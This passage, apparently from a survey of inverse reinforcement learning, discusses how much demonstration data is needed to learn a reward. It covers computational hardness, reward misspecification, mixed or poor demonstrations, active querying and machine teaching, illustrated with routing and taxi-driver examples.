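*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports much faster learning when the mixture includes expert data. On four simulated robots, the learner reached 90% of the expert's performance after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

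The problem is harder when the learner cannot do everything the expert does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that a modest amount of data can then be enough even when the computation is intractable. Its method, STILE, compares every pair of candidate policies and chooses the one whose behaviour is closest to the recordings. Suppose the candidates are the 4¹⁰⁰ policies that always make the same turn at a given junction of the driver's town, while the real driver's turns vary with the time of day. Ignoring constants, about 14,000 independent recorded moves would keep the sampling error to a tenth of the largest total, but STILE would have to compare about 10¹²⁰ pairs.

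Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues, which shows that without further assumptions, any method may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with H, even if it can ask for the expert's own estimate of each action's value. They avoid this by assuming that the learner's policies can come close to the best available improvement in the expert's states, whatever the reward. The search then takes polynomial time. They also recommend starting some runs in states the learner can reach by itself, such as states recorded from a less skilled robot with the same body.

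Other methods avoid the inner loop by estimating each action's long-run value directly from the demonstrations. GenPQR, for example, does this with a classifier and regressions. But long-run values depend on the environment's transitions, so Swamy and colleagues doubt that these methods would give consistent rewards if the demonstrations came from different environments.

### The Google Maps study

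Large demonstration sets do not necessarily make inverse reinforcement learning intractable. Barnes and colleagues tested it on a road network with 200 million states, training on 110 million trips from Google Maps users, recorded over two weeks. The average driving trip was 9.7 kilometres long and crossed about 100 road segments. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters.

The method learns a reward because a policy would be far too large. Each destination needs a different policy, so with S states and A actions, a table of policies would have on the order of S²A entries, while a table of rewards has only SA. Once the rewards are known, a fast graph search can find the best route for any request.

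Planning was the bottleneck. Each trip used in an update requires its own plan because its destination defines a separate task, and at first sight even a single update for the whole world would not fit in a processor's fast memory. The team therefore divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each one in parallel. They also made the planning itself cheaper in three ways:

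- **Compressing the map.** They merged road segments that had only one exit into the next segment, and split the few junctions with many exits so that the tables needed less padding. In a test region this reduced 124,402 nodes to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.
- **Starting closer to the answer.** The dynamic program usually begins with no information except the location of the destination. Starting from the best single route from each point, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds cheaply, made training 16% faster.
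- **Limiting the expensive part.** Their new method, RHIP, allows for random choices over the first few moves and then assumes that the driver takes the best route. A horizon of 10 moves gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than the full maximum entropy method.

They rejected the simpler option of choosing among the five or so routes Google Maps suggested, because the driver's actual route was often not one of them.

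Barnes and colleagues' final training run took 1.4 years of processor time on a cluster of graphics processors, or about 0.4 seconds per trip. The model matched the driver's entire route on 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, the gain was 24.1%, but the researchers measured it only in their test cities.

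Most of the improvement came from larger reward models, as the results for car trips in nine test cities show:

| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| RHIP, neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| RHIP, one parameter per edge of the road graph | 360 million | 49.3% |
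| RHIP, neural network plus edge parameters | 360 million | 50.3% |

With the largest reward model, the full maximum entropy method reached 50.1%, so RHIP's main advantage was speed. Some of the edge parameters corrected mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed, and the model learned to send drivers through it.

The study is strong evidence against the claim that large demonstration sets make the computation intractable. Each update uses only a small batch of trips, so the computation per update doesn't depend on how many are stored, and a full pass takes time proportional to the number of trips. Barnes and colleagues suggest merging trips with the same destination, which would reduce the work further. Road networks are unusually favourable, though, because the transitions are known and deterministic, and finding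 the best route is easy. The study also doesn't compare training sets of different sizes, so it doesn't show how many of the 110 million trips were necessary.

### Data that contain the answer but do not reveal it

The computation can also be intractable in a way that neither compression nor planning can fix. In *IRL is hard*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes an environment in which the demonstrations contain the answer but no efficient learner can extract it. The answer is a single bit, and the expert and the environment both run in polynomial time.

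In a simplified game, the expert picks 0 or 1 at random each round, posts it in encrypted form, and then chooses left or right. One type of expert is rewarded for going left after a 0 and right after a 1, and the other type for doing the reverse. The environment holds the decryption key, so it can give the correct reward. An observer without the key sees both types go left half the time. With unlimited computing time, the observer could break the encryption and identify the type from a single round. Without enough computing time to do that, the observer would gain nothing from watching more rounds, even a million.

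Kosoy's full construction uses two new key pairs in every round and several exchanges of messages. It also includes an adversary that exploits any pattern in the expert's messages, which forces the expert to choose them at random. Without the adversary, the expert could signal its type through a harmless pattern. Kosoy argues that no polynomial-time learner can then do significantly better than one that ignores the demonstrations.

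The argument assumes that secure public-key encryption exists. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) starts from a weaker assumption, NP-hardness, and derives limits on efficient learning by taking the number of samples into account. Its result is about learning in general, not inverse reinforcement learning. In problems with a trade-off between computation and data, a fast algorithm needs more examples than a slow one, so extra data can make the computation easier.

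Commenters on Kosoy's post objected that the environment is contrived. One was not surprised that an environment that "hates you" can prevent learning. Another argued that computational hardness rarely matters in practice unless someone creates it deliberately, as in cryptography. Programs often solve useful cases of problems that are hard in the worst case, and approximate answers are often good enough.

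Kosoy replied that hostile environments don't necessarily prevent learning, since some algorithms for repeated choices cope with an adversary by randomising. She also disagreed that hardness is rare, because a fast general solver for such problems would transform engineering and mathematics. In her view, the first counterexample found is usually extreme because extreme cases are the easiest to prove. She thought that in a typical complex environment a learner would recover some but not all of the expert's preferences. She argued that in AI safety the burden of proof is on those who think bad environments are exceptional.

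Her construction rules out a polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for every environment. Her view of typical environments is an intuition, and she offers no estimate of how much a learner would miss. The Google Maps results don't settle the question either, because matching a driver's route doesn't require recovering all of the driver's preferences.

Kosoy suggests changing the problem so that the learner can secretly take over from the expert at random times. An environment that cannot detect the switch responds to both in the same way, so the learner could try out each candidate reward and compare the results with the expert's. She expects this to allow efficient learning with a guarantee in any such environment, but leaves the details to future work.

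## When more demonstrations make the result worse

Large demonstration sets could make the learned reward worse, though they rarely make the computation intractable. The guarantees in earlier sections improve with N if the trajectories are independent runs by one expert, the expert fits the assumed model, and the learner solves the fitting problem exactly. If one of these conditions fails, adding demonstrations can make the result worse.

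Even when all their conditions hold, the guarantees describe averages or high probabilities, so more demonstrations can still make a particular estimate worse. Suppose an analyst estimates a single weight and the error is normally distributed. Doubling the number of trips reduces the typical error by 29%, but the new estimate is still further from the truth than the old one about 35% of the time. Adding one trip to an existing 50 makes the estimate worse about 48% of the time. A dip in a single learning curve is therefore weak evidence of a real decline.

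In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested learning from an expert who had to obey constraints, using between 10 and 10,000 trajectories of 10,000 steps each. The error in the learned policy fell towards zero as the number of trajectories grew if the learner included the constraints, but was large if it left them out. They attribute the large error to the expert no longer fitting the model.

### Growing confidence in the wrong reward

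More data cannot correct a wrong model. Suppose a taxi driver earns 1.54 for each hour that begins at the airport and nothing at the station. The driver has a temperature of 1 and is impatient (γ = 0.45), and so chooses the airport two-thirds of the time. If the analyst wrongly assumes γ = 0.9, the true reward of 1.54 would imply that the driver chooses the airport 80% of the time, while a reward of 0.77 would imply exactly two-thirds. More demonstrations therefore move the estimate toward 0.77, half the true reward.

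On average, each recorded decision favours the wrong reward by

(2/3)·ln(0.667/0.8) + (1/3)·ln(0.333/0.2) ≈ 0.05

natural-log units. These amounts add up over independent recordings, so the evidence for the wrong reward grows in proportion to N. With one decision per recording, the wrong reward typically leads by 1 unit after 20 recordings, which means odds of about 3 to 1. After 200 recordings it leads by 10 units, and the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

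If the analyst picks whichever of these two rewards fits better, they pick the true one 67% of the time after one recording, 30% after 20 and 2% after 200. More data makes the result worse here because the model is flawed.

The pattern changes if the weight can take any value. The estimate then settles at 0.77, and its typical error falls from about 0.93 after 20 recordings to 0.79 after 200. The error can never fall below 0.77, but more recordings do not raise it. They do make the stated uncertainty misleading. After 20 recordings, a 95% confidence interval would usually include the true weight, but after 200 it would run from about 0.44 to 1.10 and exclude it. The error can rise only if the analyst starts close to the truth, for instance with a prior centred on the true weight that the recordings then override.

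A planner using the wrong reward still imitates the driver well. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.77, it sends the taxi to the airport two-thirds of the time, just as the driver does. The mistake matters when someone uses the reward for another purpose. If a new taxi rank opens that is worth 1 an hour, it scores higher than the airport under the learned reward, but the driver would prefer the airport.

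### How much a small modelling error matters

People's behaviour departs from the standard models in many ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that assumed noisy but otherwise rational choices. Assuming the wrong model did far more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. A learner that assumes long-range planning concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

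Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any data set in a problem with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

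They also prove a more encouraging result for models in which the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward parameters. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D

where c measures the curvature. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The number of recordings doesn't appear, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data would give the true reward under the correct model. A better model of the demonstrator reduces this bound, and more recordings do not.

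For a demonstrator whose real discount factor γ* differs from the assumed γ̃, they show that D is at most

2A·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where R_max is the largest reward. For the impatient taxi driver this gives about 50, while the actual divergence is 0.05, so the formula is of little use for predicting the size of the error.

Their experiments support the optimistic result. In three small grids, simulated demonstrators either underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or were too short-sighted. Hong and colleagues calculated the demonstrators' behaviour exactly, so a shortage of recordings cannot explain the errors. Small divergences between the assumed model and the actual behaviour led to small reward errors. The same held in a lunar landing game, including with a policy trained on recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the assumed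 model came closer to the people's behaviour, the reward error fell.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They object to measuring the error as the distance between two lists of numbers, because two rewards can be very close on that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They prefer a distance that ignores shaping and scale, runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if both rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that with the standard expert models, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, which corresponds to an angle of at least 60 degrees between the two rescaled rewards. A wrong temperature doesn't have this effect for noisy experts, because it only changes the scale of the reward.

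Potential-based shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose a taxi driver earns 1 an hour at the airport. At γ = 0.9, the analyst can add shaping with a potential of −1,000 at the airport and 0 at the station without changing the optimal behaviour. But shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to design it. At γ = 0.89, a penalty of 10 remains for every hour that ends at the airport, so a planner using this reward never goes there.

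This extreme example is possible only because the reward can contain shaping terms hundreds of times larger than the driver's pay. It is no longer possible if the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the rank. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that the data identify a single best reward. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and an analyst with a short list of well-chosen features is probably closer to the optimistic case.

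Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose one taxi driver gains 0.01 an hour at the airport and another loses 0.01. At γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, they choose the airport 50.2% and 49.8% of the time, yet their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. About 50,000 decisions are enough to tell the drivers apart with reasonable confidence if the model is right, but no number is enough if an unmodelled habit shifts the driver's choices by half a percentage point. Confusing the two drivers loses very little reward in the town where the analyst recorded them, though, since both are almost indifferent.

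### When the expert's rationality is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no number of recordings is enough to learn both the expert's biases and reward without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward into actions. A driver who always goes to the airport could like the airport and plan well, hate the airport and plan as badly as possible, or have no preferences and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

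Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy perfectly, so extra demonstrations cannot help. For any reward, some planner would produce the expert's behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, acting on the inferred reward could lead to a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

The usual way to resolve such problems is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward. They argue that the habit explanation is almost as short as a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human biases and preferences is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account adds very little length.

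Critics have replied that a complicated account of human preferences could still be the shortest program that generates human behaviour. They also point out that similar reasoning would prevent physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature, because a "law" that just lists every event would compete with the real ones. These replies have some force against the habit explanation, but less against the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the realistic one.

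In practice, analysts avoid the problem by assuming how the demonstrator plans, usually that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the driver who hates the airport and always goes there. But if the assumption is wrong, more demonstrations will only increase confidence in the wrong reward.

### Mixed, poor and repeated demonstrations

The data can also be at fault, when it mixes demonstrations from people with different preferences. Suppose one driver values a toll-free route 3 units more than a toll route, and so takes it 95% of the time. A second driver values the toll route 1 unit more, and takes the toll-free route only 27% of the time. With 100 trips by the first driver, the estimated gap is about 3, with a standard error of 0.47. If ten of the second driver's trips are added, the estimate falls to about 2.1. If 100 are added, it falls to 0.45, which matches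 neither driver's preference.

Ten trips have a large effect because the estimate depends mainly on lapses, and most of these trips look like extra lapses by the first driver. As N grows, the estimate settles on a compromise if the mixture stays the same, but keeps getting worse if the second driver's share of the trips rises.

Adding trips from a slightly different driver can reduce the error when data are scarce but increase it when data are plentiful. Suppose the second driver's gap is 2.5 instead of −1. Adding 100 of this driver's trips to 100 of the first driver's reduces the typical error from 0.47 to about 0.40, because the larger sample more than makes up for the bias. Adding 2,000 of the second driver's trips to 2,000 of the first driver's raises the error from 0.11 to about 0.29.

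A single poor trajectory can also distort the reward. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) addresses this problem in training an off-road robot. In one example, an expert makes an unnecessarily wide detour through grass. If the detour crosses 30 metres of grass and the planner's route crosses 20, no positive cost per metre gives the detour a lower total cost, but an algorithm that assumes the expert is optimal keeps lowering the cost of grass to reduce the difference between the routes' costs. The robot then crosses grass too readily elsewhere, including where other demonstrations avoid it.

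Their remedy is to normalise each update by the total amount of terrain the path covers. Both routes then count as 100% grass, so comparing them no longer lowers the cost of grass, and the analyst does not have to find and delete the detour.

Repeated trajectories are harmless if the model is right, although they may add little information. If the model is too simple, they change where its predictions are wrong. Suppose commutes imply a toll weight of 1 and all other trips imply 2, because the analyst left out a feature that affects only some roads. With 100 trips of each kind, each about equally informative, a single fitted weight is about 1.5. Adding 1,800 commutes lowers it to about 1.05, which makes predictions better for commutes and worse for other trips.

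Copies do more damage if the analyst treats them as independent. If 20 recordings favour a reward by 3 to 1, storing each one ten times raises the apparent odds to about 59,000 to 1 without adding any information.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) varied the quality of demonstrations by ranking them by their true total reward and keeping either the best or the worst 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. On a simple pole-balancing task, both MinSubFI, the method the paper introduces, and the older T-REX still outperformed the best demonstrations as quality fell. On most of the other tasks, MinSubFI handled worse demonstrations better than the alternatives, though T-REX did exceptionally well on a simulated running robot. The harm from poor demonstrations therefore depends heavily on the method. The experiment changes quantity and quality together, so it cannot separate their effects.

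### Imperfect experts who narrow down the reward

Poor demonstrations can be useful if the analyst knows a limit on how far they fall short of optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal expert with suboptimal ones whose limits are known. A reward is feasible only if, from every starting state, the optimal expert is optimal under it and each of the others falls short by no more than their limit.

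Suppose hourly rewards at the taxi ranks lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. As before, a driver who always goes to the airport and stays there rules out only the rewards that favour the station, which leaves half of all reward pairs. A second driver stays all day at the starting rank. If that is the station, the driver falls short of the optimal return by nine times the difference between the two rewards. If the analyst knows that this shortfall is at most 0.9, the difference can be at most 0.1, and less than a tenth of all pairs remain feasible.

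The second driver adds information because they behave differently from the first and still do nearly as well. Neither a driver who copied the first nor one whose shortfall could be as large as 9 would add any.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set, even when none of them is optimal.

These results depend on the stated limits being correct. If the true reward for the airport is 0.5 higher than for the station, the second driver falls short by 4.5. An analyst who sets the limit at 0.9 therefore excludes the true reward, and more recordings of the two drivers won't make it a candidate again.

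Extra experts also increase the amount of data needed to estimate the feasible set. Poiani and colleagues prove that the task is at least as hard as with a single expert, which already takes on the order of SA(S + log(1/δ))/((1 − γ)²ε²) calls to a generative model. The suboptimal experts add a second lower bound of order

ξ²·S·log(1/δ)/(π_min³·ε²)

where ξ is the largest permitted shortfall and π_min reflects how rarely the suboptimal experts take their actions. This bound applies when ξ is smaller than π_min, and in that case simple uniform sampling needs no more than the larger of the two amounts, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The extra experts therefore make the feasible set smaller but can make it harder to estimate. Poiani and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, and they leave practical algorithms for later.

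### Planning too far ahead with too little data

The choice of planning horizon can also make the result worse. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) found that learners often imitate the expert better with a lower discount factor than the expert's. The paper bounds the loss by the sum of two terms. One comes from estimating the reward with limited data and grows with the learner's discount factor γ̂. The other comes from planning less far ahead than the expert and disappears when γ̂ equals the expert's discount factor γ₀. The best γ̂ may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀.

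Xu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of grid task with γ₀ = 0.99 and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. With little data, the number of errors usually fell as γ̂ increased and then rose sharply. The best γ̂ was below 0.99 for every amount of data and both algorithms tested. To choose γ̂ without knowing the true reward, they learned from 80% of the recorded state-action pairs and tested 20 values of γ̂ on the rest. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

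The experiments are more convincing than the theory. For a grid with 100 states, four actions and 1,000 recorded pairs, the first term of the bound at γ̂ = 0.99 can exceed 5,000 times the largest reward, although no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward. The proof also relies on the number of policies that can be optimal growing with the horizon, starting from only one at γ̂ = 0. This fails if the reward is unrestricted, because a reward of 1 for the actions a policy chooses and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at γ̂ = 0. The explanation seems to need some restriction on the reward, such as requiring it to depend on a short list of features.

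These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong discount factor can be disastrous. Xu and colleagues use the same wrong factor to learn the reward and to plan with it, and they evaluate only the resulting actions. The two errors can then largely cancel, as they did for the impatient taxi driver.

At the best horizon, the number of errors fell steadily as data increased, so the results do not show that additional demonstrations are harmful. The overfitting came from having too few demonstrations for the chosen horizon, and adding more is one remedy.

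A fixed computing budget could also make the result worse, although there seem to be no published tests of this. Suppose a program can compare 10,000 random sets of three weights with all the recorded moves. With ten times as many moves and the same budget, it can try only 1,000 sets, unless it first combines repeated moves. The best set it finds will typically be about twice as far from the best possible weights, while the sampling error falls to about a third of what it was. The result gets worse only if the search was the main source of error. Even then, the program could use a random subset of the moves and do as well as before.

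### Experiments with different numbers of demonstrations

There is little direct evidence that results get worse as the number of demonstrations grows. In most experiments, they improve and then plateau. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) used between 10 and 1,000 trajectories from a simulated radar with a single reward. Errors in both value and predicted actions fell sharply with more trajectories, partly because the learner also used them to estimate the transition probabilities.

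*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for one, three, five and ten trajectories on three simulated robots. Ten trajectories did better than one on all three robots, but three trajectories were often nearly as good as ten. On a one-legged hopper, the average return fell slightly, from 893 with three trajectories to 889 with five and 886 with ten, but these differences are well within the variation between repeated runs.

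*Generalize and Guide* (2026) also found that success rose with the number of demonstrations and then levelled off. On one simulated button-pressing task, five demonstrations were enough for 80% success. Success levelled off earlier on some other tasks. The paper suggests this may be due to the reward model or the reinforcement learning algorithm, neither of which more demonstrations would fix.

The clearest decline is in *BC-IRL* (2023), which compares its own method with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an older method that trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The success rates under training conditions and in two harder tests were:

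| Demonstrations | AIRL, training | AIRL, medium test | AIRL, hard test | BC-IRL, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 84% | 48% | 56% |
| 50 | 96% | 88% | 40% | 70% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 38% | 76% |

In the hard test, AIRL did worse with more demonstrations, while BC-IRL improved. AIRL may have fitted the training conditions more closely and so done worse in very different ones. But its results varied by 9 percentage points either way with 25 demonstrations and by 6 with 100, so the ranges overlap. The paper's text also gives 42% for 25 demonstrations, not the 48% in its table, which would make the decline smaller. In the medium test, AIRL improved with every increase in the number of demonstrations.

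## Choosing demonstrations and judging when there are enough

In most of the experiments so far, the learner took whatever demonstrations it received. An analyst who can choose what the expert demonstrates may need far fewer demonstrations, because many in a random collection repeat what earlier ones showed. The analyst also needs a way to tell when to stop collecting them, since the worst-case bounds are usually too large to use as a stopping point.

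### Asking the expert about particular states

In active learning, the learner chooses which queries to make. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) brought the idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and predicts how the expert would act in each state under each reward. It then queries the expert for the action to take in the state where these predictions are most uncertain.

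In the best case, this greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards and the expert is perfectly consistent. If every answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten questions are enough. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) developed an algorithm from this idea and proved a bound on its sample complexity. But a fixed environment may not allow such informative questions. In the town with two candidate routes, the driver's choice shows only whether the toll weight is above or below 1, however often the analyst asks.

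The most uncertain state is also not always the most useful one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here with two junctions. At the first, the left turn is better by either 4 or 6 units, with equal probability. At the second, each turn is independently worth 3 units with probability 0.9 and 2 units with probability 0.1. The learner's uncertainty about the driver's choice probabilities, measured by entropy, is 0.69 at the first junction and 0.60 at the second, so the 2009 rule selects the first. But an answer there cannot improve the learned policy, which already turns left. An answer at the second junction could, because the learner doesn't know which turn is better there.

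Another rule, proposed in 2023 by Sehee Kweon and colleagues, has the expert demonstrate whole trajectories that pass through states where the expert's next action is hard to predict. It failed when Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail", a state the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert chooses at random and the next action is always hard to predict. The rule therefore chose the jail for every demonstration, which provided no useful information.

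*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses possible loss instead. It samples rewards that fit the demonstrations, calculates how much the current policy would lose under each, and looks for questions that reduce a high percentile of these losses. This avoids questions about the jail, where no policy can lose anything. However, as Bajgar and colleagues point out, a large possible loss from one starting state may come from a decision much later in the trip. Asking only for the first action would then miss that decision.

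Bajgar and colleagues' own method, PAC-EIG, classifies the current policy's action in each state as correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative. It then asks for the demonstration that should reduce uncertainty about these classifications the most. They prove that the expected number of questions is at most

4h·A²(A − 1)³·S / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

where β is one over the expert's temperature and h is the initial uncertainty, which is at most ln 3 × S × A(A − 1). The bound therefore grows as S². It applies to a noisy expert but assumes that the learner knows β and the transition probabilities.

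Like the older bounds, the formula is a poor guide to practice. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it gives about 1.5 trillion questions. In a test on random 10-by-10 grids with the same β, ε and δ, a version of PAC-EIG met the target within 50 questions. This version gives more weight to states the learned policy visits often, which helped because each grid had only two starting points. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as the risk-based rule.

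The best questions also depend on whether the analyst wants the reward or a good policy. Once it is clear that a road is bad enough to avoid, more questions about it won't improve the policy, but learning the reward still requires finding out how bad the road is. Bajgar and colleagues therefore give a second rule, Reward-EIG, which chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward. On the grids with two starting points, it produced worse policies than the weighted rule. On 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well at learning both the reward and a good policy.

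### Exploring without a simulator

These methods assume that the learner knows where every action leads and can ask about any state. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop both assumptions. Their algorithm, AceIRL, has to travel to a state from the normal starting point before it can learn anything there. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a policy for exploring the environment.
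2. Follow it for a fixed number of episodes, recording where each action leads and what the expert would do in each state visited.
3. Update the estimates of the transitions, the expert's policy and the reward, along with a bound on the remaining error.
4. Stop if the error bound is at most a quarter of the permitted error.

The uncertainty about the reward for an action in a given state falls as one over the square root of the number of visits. A simple "greedy" version of the method explores the states where the uncertainty is currently largest. The full version predicts how much uncertainty will remain after the next batch of episodes and ignores policies that are very unlikely to be optimal.

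Ignoring logarithmic factors, both versions need at most on the order of H⁵·R_max²·S·A/ε² samples, where R_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the permitted error in the long-run value of actions. Lindner and colleagues prove the same rate for uniform sampling with a generative model. The full version also has a second bound, which can be smaller when the best action in each state is clearly better than the next best.

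The equal rates hide a large practical difference. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports how many samples each method took to bring the policy's loss below 40% of the gap between the best and worst possible policies:

| Task | Uniform sampling, generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
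| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Small grid | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

On the first two tasks, AceIRL used 40% to 50% fewer samples than random exploration but about six times as many as sampling with a generative model. On the small grid, choosing where to explore made no difference. The first two rows use batches of 50 episodes. With batches of 200, the full version of AceIRL needed 16,160 samples on the four paths, nearly as many as random exploration, because it updated its plan less often.

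The expert has to say what they would do at every step of the exploration, so collecting 10,780 samples requires 10,780 answers. This works better when the expert is a computer program than when it is a person.

### Changing the environment to ask a better question

If the existing roads don't offer an informative choice, the analyst may be able to change them. Suppose the driver's distance weight is 1 and the toll weight is somewhere between 0 and 16. The analyst closes streets so that avoiding two tolls takes 16 extra blocks. If the driver takes the detour, the toll weight is at least 8, and the next closure makes the detour 24 blocks to test whether the weight is at least 12. Each choice halves the range, so four closures narrow the toll weight to a range of 1, which no number of trips on the original roads would have done.

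Amin and Singh apply the same binary search to a reward that can differ in every state. With 100 states it takes about 20 environments, but only because the analyst sees the expert's choice in every state of each one. Finding one state's reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about seven choices. If each demonstration shows a single choice, then after finding the best and worst states, the analyst needs nearly 700 demonstrations for the other 98. The method also assumes an optimal expert. A noisy expert would have to make each choice several times, especially near the point of indifference.

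Amin and Singh also give a method for an analyst who can make only some changes, such as moving the walls of a maze. For each of several possible mazes, the method estimates how many of the remaining rewards each possible response from the demonstrator would rule out. The analyst then builds the maze that rules out the most in the worst case. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a given reduction with n mazes, this method comes close to that reduction with n times a logarithmic factor.

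In tests on 10-by-10 mazes with rewards from 0 to 10, the error in the recovered reward was more than 5 after a single maze. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 when this method chose the mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random strategies. This method reached 0.97 after 16 rounds, while the random strategies seemed to level off. Few other experiments measure the recovered reward directly.

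### How few demonstrations a teacher needs

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose demonstrations more efficiently than a learner can ask for them. Cakmak and Lopes (2012) introduced an algorithm that selects the most informative demonstrations in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. It starts with all possible reward weights and repeatedly adds the trajectory that rules out the largest volume of them.

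*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) explains a flaw in measuring progress by volume. Suppose a driver has two equally good routes and demonstrates both. The toll weight must then have an exact relationship to the other weights, so the possible weights form a flat surface with zero volume. The algorithm stops because there is no volume left to remove, even though the surface may contain many different rewards.

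Brown and Niekum instead treat teaching as a set-cover problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here each item is an inequality the reward must satisfy, and each set contains the inequalities one demonstration reveals.

A small grid modelled on their example shows how this works. The top row contains the goal, a grey cell and a white cell, from left to right. The bottom row contains three white cells. Leaving a white cell costs w and leaving the grey cell costs g, with no discounting. The teacher knows that w = 1 and g = 5. The algorithm, called SCOT, then proceeds as follows:

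1. Find the best policy. From the top right, going through the grey cell costs 1 + 5 = 6 and going around it costs 4, so the best route goes around.
2. Compare the best action in each cell with the alternatives. The choice at the top right implies g ≥ 3w, and the choice at the bottom middle implies g ≥ w. Avoiding wasted moves implies that neither cost is negative.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. If w ≥ 0 and g ≥ 3w, the others follow.
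4. List the inequalities that a demonstration from each starting cell reveals. The trip from the top right reveals both of the remaining ones, and every other trip reveals only w ≥ 0.
5. Choose the trip that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

One trip from the top right is therefore enough. If each trip instead started at random from one of the five cells other than the goal, the analyst would need 14 trips for a 95% chance that at least one started from the top right.

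This single trip provides as much information as the complete policy, but it doesn't show that g is 5. Values of 4 and 500 for g lead to the same policy, so no set of trips on this grid can distinguish between them.

On random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, SCOT selected an average of 17 state-action pairs, and a learner trained on these chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The 2012 algorithm stopped after about eight pairs, even with its most accurate volume estimates, and the learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states. SCOT took about a second per grid, while the 2012 algorithm took nearly three hours.

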